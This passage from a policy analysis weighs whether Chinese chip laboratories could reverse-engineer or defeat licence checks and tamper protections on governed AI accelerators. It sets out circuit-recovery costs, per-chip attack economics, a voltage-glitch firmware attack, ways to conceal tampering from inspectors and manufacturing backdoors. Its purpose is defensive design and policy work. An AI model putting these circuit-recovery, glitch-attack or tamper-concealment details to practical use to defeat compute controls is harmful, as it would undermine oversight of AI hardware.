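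These claims come from the company or from an article about its business, and "analysed" could mean anything from cutting a few cross-sections to recovering a full circuit diagram. The 5 nm claim is plausible if it refers to cross-sections, since TechInsights also makes them at that node. It is much less certain that Cellix has recovered a large circuit at 5 nm.

To recover a circuit under the Zhengzhou contract in 2021, Cellix had to open a chip, photograph every layer, join the images, trace the wires and arrange the result into a diagram that an engineer could follow, with the clock, reset and test circuits identified. The work took 36 days and cost 719,250 yuan, about $110,000. Cellix used two scanning electron microscopes, which it valued at three million yuan each. It assigned 15 engineers to process images, 30 to extract the circuit and another 30 to organise it.

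The report doesn't name the chip or its process. Cellix's checking software flagged 421,990 power connections, all of which the company judged harmless, so the chip may have had a few hundred thousand logic cells. By comparison, an H100 has the equivalent of 20 billion gates, if it uses four transistors per gate on average. The university was also supposed to provide technical documents, and the diagrams were to follow the chip's published specification. The maker of a governed accelerator would be unlikely to publish a specification for its licence check.

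Cellix is more direct evidence than SMIC that the skill carries over. It sells failure analysis, process analysis and circuit recovery from the same laboratory, and according to Finet, it also offers to look for security weaknesses in chips. Researchers also move between these fields. The 2024 IPFA programme, mostly about failure analysis, includes a paper on recognising circuits in chip images. Deruo Cheng and Yiqiong Shi of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore helped write that paper and also worked on one of this year's most capable tools for tracing wires.

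### Reading a circuit from its images

To understand a protected function, an analyst usually needs a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections. Public research on recovering netlists from silicon mostly covers chips made with much older processes than those now in production. Karadağ and colleagues could plot the process node for 40 of the papers they surveyed, and most of those concern nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four deal with chips that use fin transistors, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that are replacing them. Another 39 papers don't disclose the node.

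This record probably understates what governments can do. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and the survey finds that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks, where people have little reason to publish. But published successes also deserve some suspicion, because Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30 papers with shared tools or data.

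Public photographs of whole 7 nm-class dies, such as SemiAnalysis' annotated picture of the Kirin 9030, show blocks but not individual wires. No wire-by-wire image of a whole chip at 7 nm or below appears to be public. Douglass and Godin describe a broad-beam machine that can strip a whole chip evenly, and they give 5 by 5 mm as a typical size. An H100 has about 32 times that area.

Photographing such a chip would take longer than stripping it. Cellix's contract required the narrowest wire to be at least ten pixels wide in its images. If the narrowest wires on an H100 are about 15 nm wide, each pixel can cover at most 1.5 nm, so one layer of the die needs about 360 trillion pixels. At ten million pixels a second, one microscope would take more than a year to photograph that layer. A region a tenth of a millimetre square would take seven minutes. An analyst who knew where to look would therefore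 need to photograph very little of the chip, but wouldn't have the design files that show where to look.

X-rays can image a chip without stripping it, and they can now resolve the smallest wires. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes 3D images of a piece of a commercial chip, taken at a resolution of 4 nm. Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies the chip as an AMD processor. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), the paper behind the announcement, reports detail down to single transistors. But the piece was less than 5 µm across, and the team had to cut it out with an ion beam and take it to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip without cutting out a piece, at a resolution of 18.9 nm.

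Laboratory X-ray machines are much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that took about ten hours to image 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, and estimates that two hours would have been enough. Even at two hours per scan, one such machine would need about 1,500 years to image a whole H100 die if its wiring is 10 µm thick, and the resolution would be suited to a far older chip.

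After a chip is imaged, software has to decide which bright lines are connected. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to this task and tested it on 14 chips from 200 nm to 20 nm. They counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as a false connection or a missing wire. After training on images from all 14 chips, the model had an error rate of 0.62% on other images from the same chips. A version trained on seven chips had an error rate of 5.53% on the other seven, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method they could reproduce.

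This is a big improvement, but a netlist needs to be almost perfect. If each error affects one wire, an error rate of 0.62% would leave 62 mistakes in a block with 10,000 wires, and a single mistake could make a check appear to do the opposite of what it does. The images in these tests also came from chips with much larger features than an H100. People can correct the mistakes by hand, and Karadağ and colleagues expect that they will have to.

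Language models have made more progress with the next step, turning a netlist into code that an engineer can read. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) split each netlist into pieces, gave the pieces to separate AI agents and used a proof tool to check the answers. This method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with six when the model was given the whole netlist at once. The median cost with a cheap model was less than a dollar.

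In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered exact descriptions of all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. Their method handles only circuits without memory, so it could not recover a licence check that has to count or store anything.

These circuits are much smaller than an accelerator but comparable in size to a small security feature. The final version of Efe and colleagues' system recovered a circuit of 4,909 gates in one of four attempts, and an earlier version recovered a simple processor of 20,794 gates in one of two. The small security blocks that Ansari describes would have under 40,000 transistors each, or roughly 10,000 gates. Given a perfect netlist of one such block, AI might well be able to make it readable.

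The hard part is getting a netlist with no errors. Efe and colleagues' proof tool compares the readable code with the netlist, so it would miss an imaging error and confirm that the code matches the wrong circuit. Designers also have some defences at this stage. Rearranging the gates without changing what the circuit does did not stop the method, but adding secret keys or disguising gates as other gates prevented it from proving that it had recovered the original design.

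AI has nevertheless weakened one argument that China could not analyse a foreign AI chip. In the Zhengzhou project, the 60 engineers who extracted and organised the circuit accounted for 400,000 yuan, more than half the total cost. Software is now taking over much of that work. Gehrmann and colleagues say that preparing and imaging the samples can still take weeks to months. People from a yield laboratory would be most useful at this stage.

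### Defeating a protection once, and thousands of times

Unlike a failed die, a governed accelerator might detect interference and erase its secrets, or sit inside a protective enclosure. Engineers who have spent their careers on SMIC's wafers would have little experience with chips designed to resist analysis. People who evaluate bank cards and other secure chips would have more, and China has its own secure-chip industry.

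SMIC's record provides very little evidence about whether its engineers could alter a chip and leave it working, because raising the yield never required circuit edit. Chinese specialists may still be able to defeat a protection on one foreign chip, because they could fail many times and would need to succeed only once.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack consists of ten delicate steps, each with a 90% chance of success. All ten would succeed 35% of the time, so a team would ruin about two chips for every one it unlocked. That hardly matters if the team wants one chip, but unlocking 10,000 would take nearly 29,000 attempts and destroy more than $500 million worth of accelerators at $30,000 each. If each set of instruments could make one attempt a week, the work would take 550 years with one set, or five and a half years with a hundred.

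A team that makes thousands of attempts has a yield problem, and SMIC's experience could help because its engineers know how to study failures and make a difficult process repeatable. If they raised the success rate of each step to 99%, the overall rate would be 90% and most of the waste would disappear. The job would still take over 200 years on one set of instruments, so repeating invasive physical work on every chip looks like a poor way to equip a large cluster, even for a state with excellent laboratories.

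A shared flaw that software can exploit would be a more realistic route. A laboratory might help to find it, but recognising it would require people who understand the circuit and its firmware. The outcome would then depend more on how well the American designer had designed the chip than on SMIC's yield.

### How much SMIC's record should change the odds

The odds rule shows how little SMIC's progress reveals about the hardest aim. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that China can defeat a given protection on thousands of chips, and assumes that this would require laboratories like the ones SMIC needed. As in the earlier illustration, there is an 80% chance that China has those laboratories. The chance of seeing SMIC's record is 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Out of 100 imaginary versions of China:

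| What China has | Versions | Versions with SMIC's record |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories and the ability to defeat the protection at scale | 30 | 15 |
| The laboratories only | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 20 | 2 |

China has the ability in 15 of the 42 versions where SMIC's record appears, or 36%. The record has a 50% chance of appearing if China has the ability and about a 39% chance if it doesn't, so it is only 1.3 times as likely with the ability. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1.3 gives odds of 3.9 to 7, which is also about 36%.

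Better evidence about the laboratories would barely change the probability. If an inspector confirmed that the laboratories could do everything SMIC needed, the "neither" row would disappear, and the probability would rise only to 37.5%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what else the staff can do.

The starting figure therefore matters far more than the yield reports. It has to reflect Cellix's work, the new AI tools and, above all, the design of the protection. A figure of 30% is probably too low for a weak check that runs only in software, and probably too high if every chip has its own well-protected key and the chips share no flaw.

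To move far from the starting figure of 36%, an analyst needs evidence that would be unlikely if China had only the laboratories, such as thousands of governed accelerators running there without valid licences. If that were five times as likely with the ability as without it, the probability would rise to about 74%. It would not reach certainty, because the owners might have obtained stolen licences.

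## Deciding what the assessment should change in the design and use of governed chips

A probability matters to a chip designer only if it changes what the designer builds. In the illustration above, SMIC's record raised the estimated chance that China could defeat a protection on thousands of chips from 30% to 36%. Few designers would add armour to a chip because of that increase. Most designers of governed accelerators also had a capable state in mind already, though they disagree about how to respond. Some want chips that can resist tampering even by a state, while others would accept chips on which an inspector can see signs of tampering. Sceptics doubt that anyone should rely on a chip that a hostile government holds.

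Ansari describes the possible attackers in the most detail. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and the logic that checks licences. Well-funded non-state groups could also infer a secret key from a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. Ansari assumes that only states with failure-analysis laboratories would edit circuits or reverse-engineer whole chips, and that even they could not do so on thousands of chips. The more serious danger, according to Ansari, is that a state could plant a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging.

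These classes overlap more than they seem to, because contract laboratories sell circuit edits for thousands of dollars. A company without its own laboratory could hire one, if that laboratory asked few questions about the work.

### Chips that should withstand a state

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) want it to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". They intend it for governments that distrust each other but want to agree on limits to AI development. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) argues that governments can impose such rules only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around them.

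In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor shares one sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes the secrets from both chips and blows many microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently.

A laboratory would have to get through the enclosure without triggering the sensors before it could use any of the skills SMIC's engineers have. The sensors would need to work while the chip is unplugged, so the enclosure would probably need its own power supply.

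*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) develops an alternative in which scattered security blocks would each check for an up-to-date authorisation. The same team had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, but they warn that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure in such a design. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay as small as planned. A budget of 40,000 transistors looks tight if each block must also hide its power use and detect voltage glitches.

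Neither design is ready, and Ansari notes that neither has been tested against physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but unsure how secure it will be. Ansari also quotes another account of the design, which says that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

Even if SMIC's record is strong evidence of Chinese skill, it gives flexHEG's designers little reason to change their specification. They already plan to publish the whole design so that every government can check it for backdoors. A Chinese laboratory would therefore gain little by working out the circuit from images, which is the part of the job that best suits its skills. It would still have to extract a key or disable the mechanism without triggering the sensors, and SMIC's yields are very weak evidence of whether it could.

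Weak evidence would not justify a less secure design either. Cellix and other Chinese laboratories would still exist, and a chip designed in 2027 could be in use in the early 2030s, after Chinese engineers have had several more years of practice.

The record matters more for the cost of attacking each chip. Suppose each attempt uses up a $30,000 accelerator and $20,000 of laboratory time. If 35% of attempts succeed, as in the earlier example of ten delicate steps, each unlocked chip costs about $143,000. If experienced engineers raise the success rate to 90%, the cost falls to about $56,000. A designer who wants to make attacks uneconomic should therefore assume that the attackers are experienced.

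The defender's budget is also limited. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly backed the scheme. For a $30,000 accelerator, these increases are $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively. The enclosure must also let out hundreds of watts of heat and almost never register a repair or a knock as an attack. If false alarms destroyed 1% of the chips each year, the losses would use up the whole 5% in five years.

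### Chips that show signs of tampering

A chip that only has to show signs of tampering is easier to build than one that has to prevent it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests making chips tamper-evident as a first step towards making them tamper-proof. It says tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can examine the hardware from time to time. Ansari goes further and treats tamper evidence as the right standard against states, by analogy with nuclear inspections.

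Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on whether the state is willing to cheat openly, as well as on its skill. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to appear to comply, from overt ones, who don't care if others discover their violations. Tamper evidence deters only covert adversaries. It can support claims about what a chip has done, because an inspector who finds a broken seal will stop trusting the chip's records. A promise about what the chip will do in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip when breached, because the owner could otherwise break the seal openly and keep computing.

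Tamper evidence therefore offers no protection for smuggled accelerators, however weak the evidence about SMIC.

Where inspections do take place, the main question is whether a good laboratory could conceal its work. Failure analysis gives little practice at this, because nobody needs a failed die to look untouched afterwards. Some of the skill Huawei has gained from bonding stacked dies might help someone close a package again. But resealing an enclosure so that it matches the manufacturer's record of its surface is a different task, and neither SMIC's yields nor Huawei's packages show that anyone in China can do it.

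Concealment mostly affects how many chips an inspector has to examine. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, its owner has tampered with 1,000 of them, and the inspector chooses chips at random.

| Chance of recognising a tampered chip | Chips inspected | Chance of catching the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 10% | 300 | 26% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 95% |

If a skilled laboratory can hide nine traces out of ten, inspectors need to examine ten times as many chips to be equally sure of catching the owner, which is expensive but possible. If SMIC's record is strong evidence, a treaty's negotiators should ask for larger samples and a detailed record of each enclosure before it leaves the factory. They would want some of this even if the evidence were weak, because inspection rights would be hard to renegotiate if China's laboratories proved better than expected.

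Random inspection is much worse at catching small-scale tampering. If the owner has opened only ten of the 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 and recognises every trace of tampering has a 3% chance of finding one of the ten. Opening ten chips may be enough to find a flaw that all the others share. Petrie and Aarne ask only that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected, so the design must ensure that tampering with a few doesn't unlock the rest.

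The owner could also destroy the opened chips and report them as broken or lost. Ansari suggests checking chips against a registry, which would reveal missing ones, and examining some in cross-section. The inspectors would then need their own failure-analysis laboratory.

### Doubts about relying on the chip at all

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, has cautioned against relying on hardware mechanisms in chips that a hostile state holds. RAND, an American research institute, is less definite. Its report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, quoted by Ansari, calls for more research into keeping them secure "even when in the physical possession of an adversary". It also notes that existing security features, designed for data centres that several customers share, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

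RAND's point is about the chips and would hold even if SMIC had never made a 7 nm-class processor. Some physical attacks also require much less than a failure-analysis laboratory. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which the attacker replaces a device's firmware and then disturbs the voltage just as the device checks the manufacturer's signature. A device without protection against this may accept the false firmware. Weak evidence about SMIC is therefore a poor reason to trust an untested chip.

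Strong evidence would matter most to a government deciding whether to allow sales to China of chips it would otherwise ban. In 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department reward chip companies for adding security features, possibly with more lenient licensing for lower-risk customers in China. O'Gara and colleagues think confidence might need to be "extremely high" before governments rolled back export controls, and they expect governments to want several layers of defence even then. Evidence that China has good laboratories would be another reason to wait, but even without it, a government that demands such confidence should refuse the sale until the protection has survived serious testing.

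An imperfect protection is easier to justify when it does not lead to extra sales. CNAS suggests adding a firmware licence check to chips that companies already plan to export to places with a high risk of smuggling. If a Chinese laboratory defeats the check, the exporter is little worse off than without it, as long as officials haven't relaxed other controls because they trusted it. The check might still stop smugglers who have no laboratory.

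Someone therefore has to attack the chips before governments rely on them. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that no commercial service can fully simulate an attack by a well-resourced state. They want standards for how much expertise, time and access testers should have. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose this interest.

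SMIC's record helps in deciding whom to hire for the test team. A team of only software specialists would not represent the opponent, even if the evidence about SMIC were weak. The team should include engineers who have located faults in FinFET chips, prepared slices for electron microscopes and edited circuits, and it should have enough chips to ruin dozens while practising.

### How long protection would take

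In a security agenda published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against state-level adversaries. The estimate appears in a proposal for a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store an AI model's learned parameters and run the model without letting them out. A governed accelerator is a different device but would need a similar enclosure. Gekker and colleagues warn that putting a full AI processor inside such an enclosure is much harder than protecting the simpler chips in today's security modules. FIPS 140-3, the existing American standard for security modules, does not explicitly cover attacks by states.

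The agenda does not derive the range of 18 months to four years, but cites a five-page chapter in a 2023 book on encryption technologies. CNAS gave the same range as its own estimate in a January 2024 report, and Ansari credits it to that report, so the three sources probably share one estimate. CNAS's figure was for "adequate" hardware security, and it said the defences needed would depend on where the chips were used. Gekker and colleagues apply the figure to a stricter goal, protection against states, which is the hardest case.

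| Source | Work to be done | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Adequate tamper evidence and tamper-proofing | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie and colleagues | Research and development for flexHEG | Several years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Adding the hardware to all leading chip designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Replacing older chips in frontier AI development | 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Ansari | Widespread deployment after development | 4 years |
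| Gekker and colleagues | Tamper resistance against states | 18 months to 4 years |
| Gekker and colleagues | A complete secure weight module | Several years |

The estimates of deployment time are somewhat better supported than those of development time. Petrie and Aarne took the replacement period from Epoch AI's figures on how quickly new Nvidia generations had displaced old ones, but they call their figure for changing the designs a rough estimate.

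If leading firms began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, based on the range. After four years of deployment, the chips would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne had hoped that flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable for anything built into the chip itself.

AI might shorten the work. Gekker and colleagues report that the best models solved under 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024 and over 75% by late 2025. They also expect AI to make formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified, much cheaper. That could speed up the design of a secure processor, but engineers would still have to manufacture the enclosure, attack it and build a better one.

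If SMIC's record is strong evidence that China can analyse foreign chips, Chinese laboratories may be able to start analysing the first governed chips as soon as they get samples, and might soon defeat a weak early version. Firms could still sell that version for lower-risk uses, as CNAS suggests, while developing a stronger one. If the record is weak evidence, there may be more time, but how much is unknown. Firms that waited for proof of Chinese skill would need at least 18 months to respond, by CNAS's estimate, and could not add an enclosure to chips they had already lost track of.

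### Whether China would still want to defeat foreign chips

SMIC's progress may also reduce China's need to unlock foreign chips. Suppose three Huawei accelerators at $20,000 each can do the work of one foreign accelerator. A buyer who can get them has little reason to pay more than $60,000 for an unlocked foreign chip. At the costs in the earlier example, an experienced team could stay just under that limit, at $56,000 a chip, but an inexperienced team would spend $143,000. If Huawei improved its chips so that two could do the same work, the limit would fall to $40,000, which is below either team's costs.

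SMIC's success therefore gives engineers experience that could make an attack cheaper, but it also produces chips that make the attack less worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on supply. If Huawei has sold every accelerator SMIC can make, a Chinese AI company can't buy three more, and an unlocked foreign chip could be worth far more than $60,000 to it. A government might also pay well above the market price for military uses or to avoid falling behind in AI.

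Even if Huawei chips were plentiful, the Chinese government might still want to examine foreign chips for backdoors or learn from their design. But these aims require only dozens of samples, so they would give it no reason to unlock thousands.

Better Chinese chips also weaken the case for governed chips. A control on American accelerators can't limit AI development in China if Chinese companies train their models on Huawei's. Ansari warns that controls built into chips depend on a few countries dominating advanced manufacturing, and estimates that this dominance will end between 2032 and 2036. On the timetable above, governed chips would only just be in widespread use by then. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation.

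A treaty that limited AI development in China would therefore have to cover Chinese-made accelerators too. Petrie and Aarne propose enclosures and secure processors that could be added to existing chips, partly for countries that can't buy Nvidia's latest products. SMIC would then be making the chips that the treaty's inspectors had to trust. It could defeat the controls without cutting a chip open, by leaving a hidden connection in the wiring during manufacture. The inspectors would have to take apart random samples of SMIC's chips to look for that connection.
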